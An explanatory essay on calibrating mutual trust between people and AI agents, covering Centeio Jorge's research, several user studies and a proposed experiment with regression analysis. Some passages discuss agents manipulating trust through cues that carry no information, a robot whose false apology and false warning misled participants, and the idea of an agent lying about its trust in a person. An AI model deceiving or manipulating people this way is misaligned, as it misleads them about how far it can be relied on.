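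Weighing effort against reward can still help an agent predict choices between honest options. In 2022, Centeio Jorge and colleagues speculated that an agent might estimate a person's perceived effort and reward by observing repeated behaviour, but they considered how to do this an open question. Suppose a collector always picks the nearer of two products worth ten points each, but walks 15 steps further for one worth 20. The agent can infer that he would rather gain ten extra points than avoid 15 extra steps, and use this to predict which requests he will accept.

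### A table of who can, will and may

The interdependence and trust analysis table, which Centeio Jorge and her co-authors developed from Johnson's Coactive Design, is a simpler way to record such beliefs. It splits a job into small tasks and lists three options for each: the human does it alone, the machine does it alone, or they do it together. For each option, a designer enters a tick or a cross for whether the performer can do the task, whether they will, and whether external factors such as safety rules allow it. An option is feasible only if it has three ticks.

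In the table's example, a person and a kitchen robot make fries. The robot isn't allowed to hold a knife, so only the person can chop the potatoes. The person is willing to peel potatoes with the robot but not alone, so peeling together is feasible but leaving it to the person is not. Willingness therefore depends on the person's role in the task, which a single willingness score would not capture.

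Requiring three ticks also avoids the weakness of a weighted sum, in which great willingness can make up for a lack of competence. But ticks hide differences of degree. A driver who succeeds 95 per cent of the time and one who succeeds 60 per cent might both get a tick for competence.

Experts judged the table in two rounds. Four researchers, interviewed in pairs, tried an early version with 24 cells to fill in for each task and found it overwhelming, so the team cut it to nine. Five other experts, two of them firefighters, then used the shorter version to plan how a firefighter and a robot would search a burning building. They agreed on a completed table, and four of the five said it would support planning.

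The group mostly discussed what the entries meant. Of the 50 labels the researchers attached to the group's remarks, 44 concerned the definitions of the qualities, roles and subtasks. For example, they had trouble deciding whether a firefighter who steers the robot by remote control is doing the task alone or with the robot. The answer affects trust as well as planning, because a collision is evidence about the firefighter if steering is the firefighter's task, but about the pair if it is a joint task.

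The experts also asked for answers between yes and no, and for criteria to choose between feasible options. The exercise tested whether people found the table useful, but not whether the ticks were right, since no one went on to search a building. Centeio Jorge acknowledges that the table assumes full knowledge of every teammate and can't show how sure anyone is of an entry. An agent that had just met a driver would have to enter a tick or a cross for her willingness, even if it had no idea how willing she was.

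### Asking people what they are willing to do

The agent could ask the human. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) proposed a study of how willingness should affect an agent's decisions. They expected the results of these decisions, and the way the agent communicates them, to affect how people collaborate.

Centeio Jorge reports the study in her dissertation. Seventy-two people each carried out two simulated rescue missions, each with a different virtual robot. Some areas were on dry ground and others were in water, where the participant's figure moved slowly and a safety sensor beeped. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they disliked entering the water, and told them that one goal was to spend as little time there as possible. After a practice round, participants rated from 1 to 6 how willing they were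 to rescue victims from areas that were near, far, dry or in water.

One robot used these ratings to decide which areas to assign to the participant. The other always gave the participant the same areas, half of them dry and half in water. Half of the participants could change the plan before a mission, and the rest had to accept it. Once a mission had started, the two robots behaved identically.

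The robot that took willingness into account added up the participant's ratings for each kind of area. If someone rated water 1 and everything else 6, each kind of dry area would score 12 and each kind of water area 7, so she would stay on land. But adding ratings can also send a participant where she is very reluctant to go. If she rates near areas 6, far areas 1, dry ground 6 and water 2, near water scores 8 and far dry ground scores 7, so the robot would send her into nearby water rather than to distant dry ground, despite her stated reluctance to enter water.

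Participants preferred robots and plans that respected their wishes, but taking willingness into account had no significant effect on how much they trusted the robot or how smoothly they thought the team worked. Both ratings were high throughout, which left little room for improvement. Participants who could change the plan performed better than those who couldn't. For urgent or critical tasks, participants seemed to think efficiency should come before their preferences. Centeio Jorge suspects that willingness matters more in longer collaborations where less is at stake.

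A person's willingness also matters for predicting what she will do. If a rescuer will not enter the water, a plan that relies on her to do so will fail, however urgent the mission is. This is true even if participants are right that a robot shouldn't spare someone a task she dislikes when lives are at risk.

The instructions supplied the dislike of water, so the study shows how people respond when a robot respects a preference it knows about. It doesn't show that an agent can find out what someone is really willing to do. A worker might exaggerate his dislike of a dull job to get out of it, or hide it to please his manager, so the agent would have to compare his answers with what he later does.

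The agent can also change a person's willingness. Centeio Jorge cites an experiment she and others published in 2023, set in a simulated house move, as evidence that people become less willing to collaborate with a machine that malfunctions. So if a car's agent raises a false alarm and the driver then follows fewer of its instructions, the agent is right to trust her less for that task. But an agent that modelled only her capabilities would infer that she had become a worse driver and take over the driving more often, when the solution is to repair the alarm.

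### No right answer to check against

One proposition accompanying Centeio Jorge's dissertation is "There is no ground truth for human behaviour models." Ground truth is an independently known correct answer used to check an estimate. No instrument can directly measure how benevolent a driver is. Centeio Jorge calls the lack of ground truth the central challenge for artificial trust and says it applies to her own formal account. Researchers who define trustworthiness, choose the measures and design the experiment may only confirm what they already assumed. Asking participants doesn't solve the problem, because people can be wrong about themselves.

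If she is right, it seems that no one can check half of the definition of appropriate mutual trust, B_a(TW_h(a)) ≈ TW_h(a), because no one can find out TW_h(a), the human's actual trustworthiness.

The objection is strong for hidden qualities such as benevolence, but weaker for behavior that can be counted, such as how often a driver keeps her lane when the agent tells her to. A count is only a sample of her disposition, but tests of the agent's trustworthiness are also only samples. However, a person supplies fewer comparable cases than an agent does, changes between them, and may react to being judged.

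#### Comparing agents with simple baselines

Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose comparing an agent that models trust with agents that always trust, never trust or trust at random. They would compare the outcomes of the agents' decisions, because this is easier than comparing the trust values. In her dissertation, Centeio Jorge adds a baseline that gives every person or task the same level of trust.

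Agents with different beliefs about a human can still produce the same outcomes. Suppose a driver follows instructions with probability 0.95 on motorways and 0.65 in town, and receives half of her instructions in each place. One agent knows this, another uses her average of 0.8 everywhere, and a third always trusts her completely. If each agent leaves her in control whenever its trust is at least 0.6, all three always make the same decision. With a higher threshold, such as 0.75, the agent with accurate beliefs would take over in town and the other two would not.

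One can also score each prediction p by its squared error, (p − o)², where o is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

| Agent | Trust on motorways | Trust in town | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows her exactly | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.138 |
| Same trust everywhere | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Always trusts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The best agent has the lowest error, but not by much. Even a perfect belief about the human's disposition has an error of 0.138, because she doesn't do the same thing every time. The error therefore doesn't measure how far a belief is from the truth. Checking the agent's calibration is more useful, for example whether the human follows about 65 per cent of instructions when the agent's trust is 0.65.

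#### The drivers it never tested

An agent that takes over from people it distrusts collects a biased record, because it never sees how they would have performed. Suppose it assesses 100 drivers, leaves 60 in control because it trusts them at 0.9, and takes over from the other 40 because it trusts them at 0.4. Of the 60, 54 drive safely, exactly as it predicted. If 28 of the other 40 would also have driven safely, their average trustworthiness was 0.7 and the agent undertrusted them by 0.3, but it could not detect this from its record.

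To detect undertrust, an evaluator has to see what happens when the agent doesn't act on its distrust. In a simulator, the evaluator can leave a random sample of distrusted drivers in control. On the road, the agent could record its ratings for a few weeks without using them. This would also show whether a low rating was accurate from the start or became accurate because the driver resented how the agent treated her.

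An agent can accurately predict that a driver will ignore detours without knowing whether she lacks the skill or the willingness to take them. An evaluator can get some evidence about which it is by changing the circumstances and seeing which explanation still predicts what she does. If she ignores detours because she is in a hurry, she should take them on a free Saturday, but if she can't read the display, she will still ignore them.

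Predictive accuracy can substitute for ground truth when an agent estimates what a person will do in a defined task, provided the tests include people the agent would have turned down. It works poorly for a general quality such as integrity, because no set of tasks covers everything the word means, so an agent that relies on such a quality should treat its estimate as a guess.

### People the agent gets wrong

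Centeio Jorge warns that giving machines the power to distrust people could harm individuals or undermine their autonomy if that power is misused. She is especially concerned about defence, where she thinks collaborative technologies could help escalate armed conflicts.

Newcomers are particularly likely to be misjudged, because the agent has no record of them. Centeio Jorge mentions models in which software agents make up for limited information with stereotypes, judging a stranger by the behaviour of others who seem similar. Suppose half the drivers in a group follow 90 per cent of instructions and the other half follow 30 per cent. An agent that trusts every member at 0.6 will predict the group's average correctly but be wrong by 0.3 about every driver. If it leaves people in control only when its trust is at least 0.7, the more reliable drivers never get a chance to show that it has underestimated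 them. An evaluator should therefore check the agent's errors about individuals as well as its average error for each group.

A language model can also judge how trustworthy a person is from a written description alone. In 2025, Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover ran 43,200 simulated experiments with five language models to see what these judgements depend on. In most cases, the models' trust depended strongly on how competent, benevolent and honest the person seemed, much as people's trust does. In some cases it also depended on the person's age, religion or gender, especially when the decision was about money. Because the people were fictional, the results show what influences a model's trust but not how often that trust is right.

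Detecting biases of this kind doesn't require ground truth. Suppose an agent reads two descriptions that are identical except for the person's religion, which has no bearing on the task, and it trusts one person at 0.8 and the other at 0.7. The two ratings should be the same, so at least one is wrong by 0.05 or more, even if no one knows the right value. Passing this test doesn't show that an agent's trust is appropriate, since an agent that trusted everyone at 0.7 would also pass.

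## Correcting a mismatch and testing the account

Suppose an evaluator finds that a driver trusts her car's agent at 0.8 in fog, where its trustworthiness is only 0.6. The manufacturer could remove the mismatch in any of three ways. It could fit a better radar and raise the agent's trustworthiness to 0.8. It could add a display of how far the sensors can see, so that she lowers her trust to 0.6. Or it could give the agent a more hesitant voice, which might lower her trust by the same amount without telling her anything about the sensors.

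They have different effects when something else changes. Suppose a fault later shortens the sensors' range and lowers the agent's trustworthiness by 0.2, and the driver has no other sign of it:

| What the manufacturer changed | Trustworthiness before the fault | Her trust before the fault | Trustworthiness after the fault | Her trust after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radar | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
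| The display of sensor range | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The voice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Only the display keeps her trust matched to the agent's trustworthiness, and only if she looks at it and understands it. But the better radar makes the car safer, which the display alone does not, so a sensible manufacturer would fit both.

Making an agent less trustworthy can also remove a mismatch. If a driver trusts an excellent agent too little, the agent could drive worse until it deserved no more trust than she gives it. Her trust would then be appropriate, but nobody would want this. A driver who trusts the agent too little needs better evidence of how well it drives. She also needs new evidence when the agent improves, because if she doesn't know about an upgrade, she will trust the agent only as much as she did before.

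### Informing and manipulating

In 2021, Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggested that an agent that judges itself correctly may be able to alter its trustworthiness "or simply how it lets the human perceive it". An agent that wants more trust could, for example, demonstrate its driving skills or pass on recommendations from third parties. It could also adjust its values to the driver's, by stopping at accidents if she cares about helping others. Stopping would change its trustworthiness towards her, while only announcing its concern for victims would change how she perceives it.

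The paper does not say which ways of changing a driver's perception are acceptable. A reasonable rule is that a cue informs her if it depends on how trustworthy the agent is, and manipulates her if it would change her trust by the same amount regardless. This rule applies Jacovi and colleagues' manipulation test to the cue instead of to the person's trust. A display of sensor range informs the driver because it changes when the sensors get worse. The hesitant voice manipulates her, even though it brings her trust to the right level.

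The voice could save her life, but an alarm that sounds only when the sensors are failing would protect her at least as well, and she would learn from it that they are failing.

People can manipulate trust with true information too. Suppose the agent drove safely on 30 of 50 foggy test stretches, and the manufacturer shows the driver ten recordings, nine of them of safe stretches. Every recording is genuine, but she is likely to conclude that the agent succeeds nine times out of ten. The manufacturer could have shown her the same mix for a much worse agent.

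An agent can also misinform the driver without manipulating her, if it overestimates itself and sincerely reports that estimate. *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* raises this problem for automated explanations. Algorithms produce these explanations too, so trust in them is desirable only if it is warranted. The paper recommends that developers specify the uses in which people can and cannot trust an algorithm. An explanation of why the agent slowed down therefore needs its own test, such as checking whether the agent still slows down when the cause it gave is absent.

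Changing an agent's appearance doesn't always correct a mismatch in trust. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on human-like agents, describes a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp in which participants tended to report more trust in an agent that looked more human. But how far they trusted its advice during the task didn't depend on whether they perceived it as a computer, a virtual entity or a human. An evaluator who used only a questionnaire would have overestimated the effect of appearance.

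An agent's mistakes may also reduce people's trust less if the agent is human-like, according to a finding by de Visser and others cited in *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023). If so, a human-like design could keep the driver's trust high after the agent has become unreliable, when she most needs to lower it.

### Warning people only when they overtrust

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested cues that appear only when a person seems to be relying on an agent too much. They define overtrust by two conditions that must hold together:

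P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

P_auto is the probability that the agent will succeed at a task, and P_trust is the person's estimate of it. P_man is the probability that the person will succeed alone, and P̂_man is the person's estimate of that. People overtrust the agent when they think it is more likely to succeed than they are (P_trust > P̂_man) but it is actually less likely to (P_auto < P_man). They undertrust it when they think it is less likely to succeed than they are but it is actually more likely to.

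This definition makes detection easier. If a participant hands a task to the agent, Okamura and Yamada infer that the first condition holds, so they need to know only whether the person or the agent would really do better. But someone who correctly puts the agent's reliability at 0.5 still counts as overtrusting it if they put their own at 0.4 when it is really above 0.5.

Participants flew a simulated drone over a road to check for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or inspect the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather, but only 50 per cent of the time after a storm began, following the sixth checkpoint. An on-screen indicator showed its reliability throughout. Okamura and Yamada told participants that people got 75 per cent of manual inspections right on average, but participants got about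 88 per cent right in the later part of the storm.

Participants in four groups received a cue if they chose automatic inspection during the storm and had also chosen it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, or a balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no cue. Of the 194 participants, 78 steered the drone off the route and didn't finish in time, which left 116 for the analysis.

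The storm and the indicator had little effect by themselves. The group without cues inspected manually 15 per cent of the time in good weather and 22 per cent in the later part of the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw the written warning increased its manual inspections from 17 to 63 per cent. It also distinguished potholes from sound road better than the group without cues, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.92 against 0.38, where 0 means guessing. None of the other three cues led to significantly more manual inspection in the storm than no cue.

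Accuracy was 72 per cent with the written warning and 60 per cent without any cue, but the five groups did not differ significantly. If manual inspection succeeds 88 per cent of the time and automatic inspection 50 per cent, a group that inspects manually 22 per cent of the time should get about 58 per cent right, and one that does so 63 per cent of the time should get about 74 per cent right. The observed figures are close to these, so the warning probably improved accuracy, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

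It is harder to say whether trust became more accurate, because Okamura and Yamada recorded participants' choices but did not ask how reliable they thought the drone was. Manual inspection was the better choice throughout the storm, so participants who obeyed the balloon without changing their minds about the drone would have done as well as those who had changed their minds. If the weather had cleared, participants who had learned when to trust the drone would have gone back to automatic inspection, but the experiment ended during the storm. It tested only overtrust, although Okamura and Yamada were preparing another experiment with changes in both directions.

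Designers can perhaps learn the most from the group without cues, whose members had accurate information in front of them but hardly used it. A display of sensor range may therefore need a warning that draws the driver's attention to it when she makes a bad choice.

### Similar values and expressions of integrity

In the 2021 account, an agent with values like the driver's has more integrity towards her. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used a simulation to study how such similarity affects trust. It varied the weight that a human and a robot each gave to health, and the level of threat they faced. When the two weights were roughly the same, the human's trust rose over the mission. When they differed, trust stayed high if the threat was low but fell if it was high.

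The result for low danger suggests how overtrust could arise. A driver whose agent cares less about safety than she does may not discover this on quiet roads, and her trust will then be too high when she reaches a dangerous one. Similar values also did not always lead to high trust. When the human and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low, because at low risk a bolder choice was more likely to bring a better short-term result and the robot seemed overcautious. Matching an agent's values to the driver's could therefore increase its integrity without increasing her trust. These results come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions about how people's trust changes.

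An agent can also try to express its integrity in words. In *Integrity Based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) recruited 182 people to estimate the calories in pictures of food with help from an AI agent. For each picture, participants chose whether to rely on the agent or on themselves. The agent gave either a basic explanation or one that stressed honesty, transparency or fairness. In the honest version, for example, the agent began by saying that honesty was important, admitted which item on the plate it couldn't identify, and explained what its 62.5 per cent confidence meant.

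The experiment distinguishes belief from choice, which Okamura and Yamada's method cannot do. Trust counts as appropriate only if the participant correctly believes which performer is better and chooses it. When the two are equally good, either choice is acceptable. Mehrotra and colleagues use the term "inconsistency with a good outcome" for cases where someone believes the agent is worse but uses it anyway, and the agent is in fact better. A driver who trusts an automatic gearbox but changes gear by hand for pleasure is similarly inconsistent.

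An evaluator should separate two parts of the agent's explanations, the statement about its confidence and the sentence about the importance of honesty. The stated confidence can inform people because it can be higher for pictures the agent recognises well, but the sentence about honesty can't, since a dishonest agent could include it too. When 160 people did this kind of task, they reported more trust in the agent that stressed honesty than in those that stressed transparency or fairness. Either part of the explanation could have caused that increase in trust.

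The basic explanations were also shorter, averaging 55 words, while the others averaged between 125 and 130. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without improving their judgement, so a difference between the basic version and the others might come from length rather than integrity. A better comparison would keep the length constant and give some participants the confidence figure without the declaration, and others the declaration without the figure.

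### Telling people how much the agent trusts them

*How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways for an agent to tell people how much it trusts them. Each of the 120 participants worked with a virtual robot for up to ten minutes in a simulated search for six victims. The robot kept separate estimates of their competence and willingness for searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. It started every estimate at zero and changed it by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 depending on what the participant did. For example, falsely reporting a critically injured victim lowered both the competence and willingness estimates by 0.4.

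One group received no information about the robot's trust. Another saw a bar chart of the robot's trust without reasons for it. The remaining four groups received explanations as short messages, long written summaries or charts with explanatory text. Afterwards, participants rated their own trust in the robot and their satisfaction on scales from 1 to 5.

| What the robot communicated | Average trust in the robot | Average satisfaction |
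|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its trust | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| Its trust, with explanations (range of four groups) | 4.09–4.24 | 4.28–4.51 |

All four groups with explanations differed significantly from the group without information, but the group with only the bar chart did not. The chart group also did not differ significantly from the groups with explanations, so these results don't show that explanations work better than the chart. A different student made each version, so the groups differed in several ways at once. Most participants were young and had a background in computer science.

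The ratings rose, but nobody compared them with how well the robot did its job, so the study doesn't show whether they became more accurate. If the robot was equally trustworthy in every group, the higher ratings may have been too high or the lower ones too low. But the explanations may have made the robot a better teammate, since people who know why it acts can coordinate with it more easily. In that case, some increase in trust would be appropriate.

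The robot's rating of the participants' competence also rose, from 0.66 without information to between 0.80 and 0.82 in three of the groups, including the one with only the chart. Centeio Jorge and colleagues think participants may have used the robot's reports as a guide to how to behave. This could improve teamwork, but it could also make the signs less valid. Participants who learn that announcing a search raises the robot's trust have a reason to announce more searches, whether or not they search more carefully. An evaluator should therefore check whether the rescue went better, as well as whether the robot gave higher ratings.

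The study provides little evidence about how people respond to distrust, because most participants behaved well and the robot's trust in them was high throughout. Centeio Jorge and colleagues note that the relationship might improve if an agent hid its low trust in a person, or even lied about it, but they consider this ethically problematic. It would also leave the person with a false second-order belief. For example, a driver who thinks the agent trusts her completely will not understand why it keeps taking control of the car.

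### Repairing trust after a failure

In her dissertation, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) describes a trust violation as behaviour by an AI agent that reduces a person's trust in it, and trust repair as the attempt to restore that trust. But a loss of trust may correct overtrust. Suppose a driver trusts an agent at 0.9 when its trustworthiness is 0.7. If a failure lowers her trust to 0.7, an apology that restores it to 0.9 makes her overtrust the agent again.

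An experiment by Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, shows how easily this can happen. Online participants played ten rounds of a search game with a robot. In each round they decided, before seeing what the robot had found, whether to add its results to the team's score. The robot lost points in every round for some participants and gained points in every round for others.

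After the third round, the failing robot apologised and said it would do better next time. The number of participants who accepted its results rose from 10 to 18, but the robot lost another 100 points in the next round. The successful robot warned that it would not identify targets accurately in the next round. The number who accepted its results fell from 23 to 13, but it then gained 300 points. Both messages were false and moved people's trust away from the robots' trustworthiness.

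Perkins and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the numbers are small. They present the messages as effective because each changed trust in the intended direction, but both made trust less appropriate. The participants seem to have corrected the error themselves, since they ignored the robot's messages after two rounds. If the robot's messages lost credibility in this way, the team might also ignore a true warning.

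An apology can be informative if its content depends on what has changed. "I misread the lane because my camera was dirty, and it is now clean" gives the driver a reason to trust the agent again, if it is true. If nothing has changed, the agent should say that it may fail again. Perkins and colleagues also suggest that a robot should sometimes not respond to a person's apparent distrust, because the cause may be frustration or distraction. For example, a driver who takes the wheel because she is angry about the traffic doesn't need reassurance that the agent is reliable.

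### An experiment that varies trust and trustworthiness separately

None of these studies tests whether a team does better because trust matches trustworthiness. Centeio Jorge and colleagues argued in their 2024 proposal for a study of willingness that, without ground truth for human trustworthiness, researchers can still check whether a model of trust improves performance, satisfaction and trust in the system. But an agent could improve all three by becoming more pleasant or more capable, without anyone's trust becoming more accurate.

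A direct test has to vary trust and trustworthiness independently. The following design is a proposal with invented numbers. Each driver is paired with one agent, and together they complete foggy stretches of road in a simulator. The researchers set the agent's reliability to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so they know its trustworthiness for this task. Separately, they lead each driver to expect one of the same three reliabilities. Combining each reliability with each expectation gives nine groups, and in three of them the driver's expectation matches the agent's reliability.

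Two levels of each would not be enough to test the claim that performance peaks when trust matches trustworthiness. If the agent's reliability were either 0.5 or 0.9, an evaluator could not tell whether performance followed a straight line or a curve.

The researchers would have to mislead six of the nine groups. This is easier to justify in a simulator than on a road, but they would still have to explain the deception afterwards. They could avoid deception by showing each driver five randomly drawn recordings of the agent. By chance, some drivers would see five successes and others only two. The drivers' expectations would then depend partly on the agent's real reliability, so the experiment would need more participants to separate the effects of expectations and reliability.

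The researchers also have to vary the driver's competence, for instance by giving drivers a clear, dim or very poor view of the road. If every driver alone succeeded 75 per cent of the time, errors in trust would change the outcome only when they crossed that threshold. The researchers can vary the agent's trust in the driver by setting its starting estimate too high, too low or correctly.

The driver and the agent also each need to make a decision that depends on their trust in the other. The driver could decide whether to hand over the wheel on half of the stretches, and the agent could decide whether to take it on the other half. If only the driver decided, the agent's trust in her could hardly affect the team's performance, so it would wrongly appear unimportant in the results.

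Before each block of stretches, the researchers would record:

- how many of the next 100 stretches the driver expects the agent to complete safely, and the agent's own estimate of this number
- how many the agent expects the driver to complete safely, and the driver's own estimate
- what the agent believes the driver's answer about the agent will be
- what the driver believes the agent's estimate of her is

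These are the two directions of trust, the two self-estimates and the two second-order beliefs from the table of conditions for appropriate mutual trust. The researchers should measure the driver's trustworthiness on separate stretches that she drives alone, before and after the main task. If they used the same stretches to measure her trustworthiness and the team's performance, the two measures would be related by definition. Measuring before and after would also show whether working with the agent had changed her trustworthiness. Frequent questions could make drivers think harder about the agent, so one group should answer them only at the end.

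### Why difference scores mislead

The obvious analysis is to subtract trustworthiness from trust and see whether teams with smaller differences perform better. This can produce a match effect where none exists. Suppose every driver trusts the agent at 0.9 and lets it drive, whatever its reliability:

| Agent's trustworthiness | Driver's trust | Difference | Stretches completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
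| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 90% |

The teams in the bottom row do better because they have a better agent. Trust is the same in every row, so it can't explain why some teams do better than others. This is true even though teams do better as the difference between trust and trustworthiness gets smaller, with a perfect correlation.

Varying trust independently, as in the nine groups, doesn't remove the problem. If performance depended only on the agent's trustworthiness, the signed difference between trust and trustworthiness would still correlate at about −0.71 with performance, because trustworthiness is part of the difference. An evaluator might therefore report that overtrust harms teams after finding only that teams perform worse with less trustworthy agents.

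Subtracting one measure from the other also magnifies measurement error. Suppose the measures of trust and trustworthiness each have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of their variation is real and the rest is measurement error. If they have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of their difference is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

### Testing for a match

A better analysis keeps trust and trustworthiness separate and lets the data determine how they combine. With T for trust and W for trustworthiness, the evaluator fits

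performance = b₀ + b₁T + b₂W + b₃T² + b₄TW + b₅W²

Researchers should first centre T and W by subtracting the same number, such as 0.7, from both. If the averages of T and W differ, subtracting each variable's own average would mean that equal centred values no longer indicate a match.

Now consider teams whose trust is as far above the centre as the agent's trustworthiness is below it, or the reverse. For these teams W = −T, and the equation becomes

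performance = b₀ + (b₁ − b₂)T + (b₃ − b₄ + b₅)T²

A match effect requires performance to curve downwards as trust and trustworthiness move apart, so b₃ − b₄ + b₅ must be negative. But the sum can also be negative without a match effect. If teams always did best with moderate trust, however trustworthy the agent was, b₃ might be −1 and b₄ and b₅ zero, giving a sum of −1. The evaluator should therefore also check that b₄ is positive, which means that trust helps more when the agent is more trustworthy.

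A simple model of handing over shows what the coefficients might look like. Suppose drivers' own chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each driver knows her own, and she hands over whenever her trust in the agent is higher. The agent then drives in a proportion T of cases and succeeds with probability W. Averaged over all drivers, the success rate on the original scale is

TW + (1 − T²)/2 = ½ + ½W² − ½(T − W)²

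The left side gives b₃ = −½, b₄ = 1 and b₅ = 0, and centring doesn't change these values. b₃ − b₄ + b₅ is therefore −1.5, which is negative, as a match effect requires. The right side shows that a mismatch lowers the team's outcome by half the square of the mismatch, and that a more trustworthy agent improves the outcome even when trust already matches trustworthiness. An analysis that used only the squared difference would leave out this improvement.

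The fitted equation also allows a stricter test. If b₃ is negative, the level of trust that gives the best performance for an agent of trustworthiness W is

T* = −(b₁ + b₄W) / (2b₃)

In the model, T* equals W, so the best trust is the appropriate trust. With real data, the evaluator can calculate T* for each of the three agents and measure how far it is from that agent's reliability.

Small mismatches will be hard to study. In this model, a mismatch of 0.2 lowers the success rate by only 2 percentage points, and one of 0.4 lowers it by 8. With success rates near 75 per cent, an experiment needs about 460 stretches per group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the 8-point loss, and about 7,350 for the 2-point loss. The real numbers would be higher, because these figures assume independent stretches and those driven by the same person are not independent.

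The researchers assign drivers' expectations of the agent but only measure their trust in it. Drivers who trust the agent more than others who received the same information may also be more relaxed or more experienced, and may do better for that reason. The evaluator should therefore check that the results hold when comparing drivers by what the researchers led them to expect. A second regression tests the account in the other direction, with the agent's trust in the driver as T and the driver's trustworthiness as W.

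### Results that would count against the account

Centeio Jorge and colleagues define appropriate trust as a true belief about trustworthiness. This definition is a choice of terms, so no experiment can refute it, but experiments can refute the claims that such trust makes teams more effective and that second-order beliefs help to achieve it.

The clearest evidence against the first claim would be a finding that high trust predicts good performance regardless of the agent's trustworthiness. In the regression, b₁ would be positive, while b₃, b₄ and b₅ would be close to zero. Teams would benefit from trust itself, perhaps because drivers who trust their agent are calmer, and designers would have a reason to increase trust rather than correct it. If only b₂ differed from zero, trust would make no difference to performance, and designers should invest in improving the agent's radar instead.

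It would be a milder problem if the match effect peaked slightly off an exact match, with teams consistently doing best when trust was 0.1 above the agent's trustworthiness. This might happen because higher trust makes drivers more cooperative, which makes the team better than expected from its members' separate records. A rise in the driver's trustworthiness between the two tests would support this explanation. The evaluator would then have to distinguish the most accurate level of trust from the most useful one.

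The results could also differ between the two directions. If the driver's trust had to match the agent's trustworthiness but the agent's trust in her made no difference, even on the stretches where the agent decided, the word "mutual" would add nothing to the account for this task. An evaluator should first check whether changing the agent's trust changed its decisions, because an agent that takes the wheel only when its trust in the driver falls below 0.3 will behave the same at 0.5 and 0.9.

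The researchers could test whether second-order beliefs are needed by running two versions of the agent. One would use its estimate of the driver's trust to decide when to explain an instruction, and the other would explain the same number of instructions at random. If both did equally well with new drivers, even when the estimates were accurate, the agent's belief about the driver's trust would be unnecessary. The driver's belief about the agent's trust in her needs a separate test, because it might affect her cooperation even if the agent's second-order belief were useless. If adding it to a model of drivers' behaviour did not improve predictions for drivers outside the data used to fit the model, there would be little reason to include it either.
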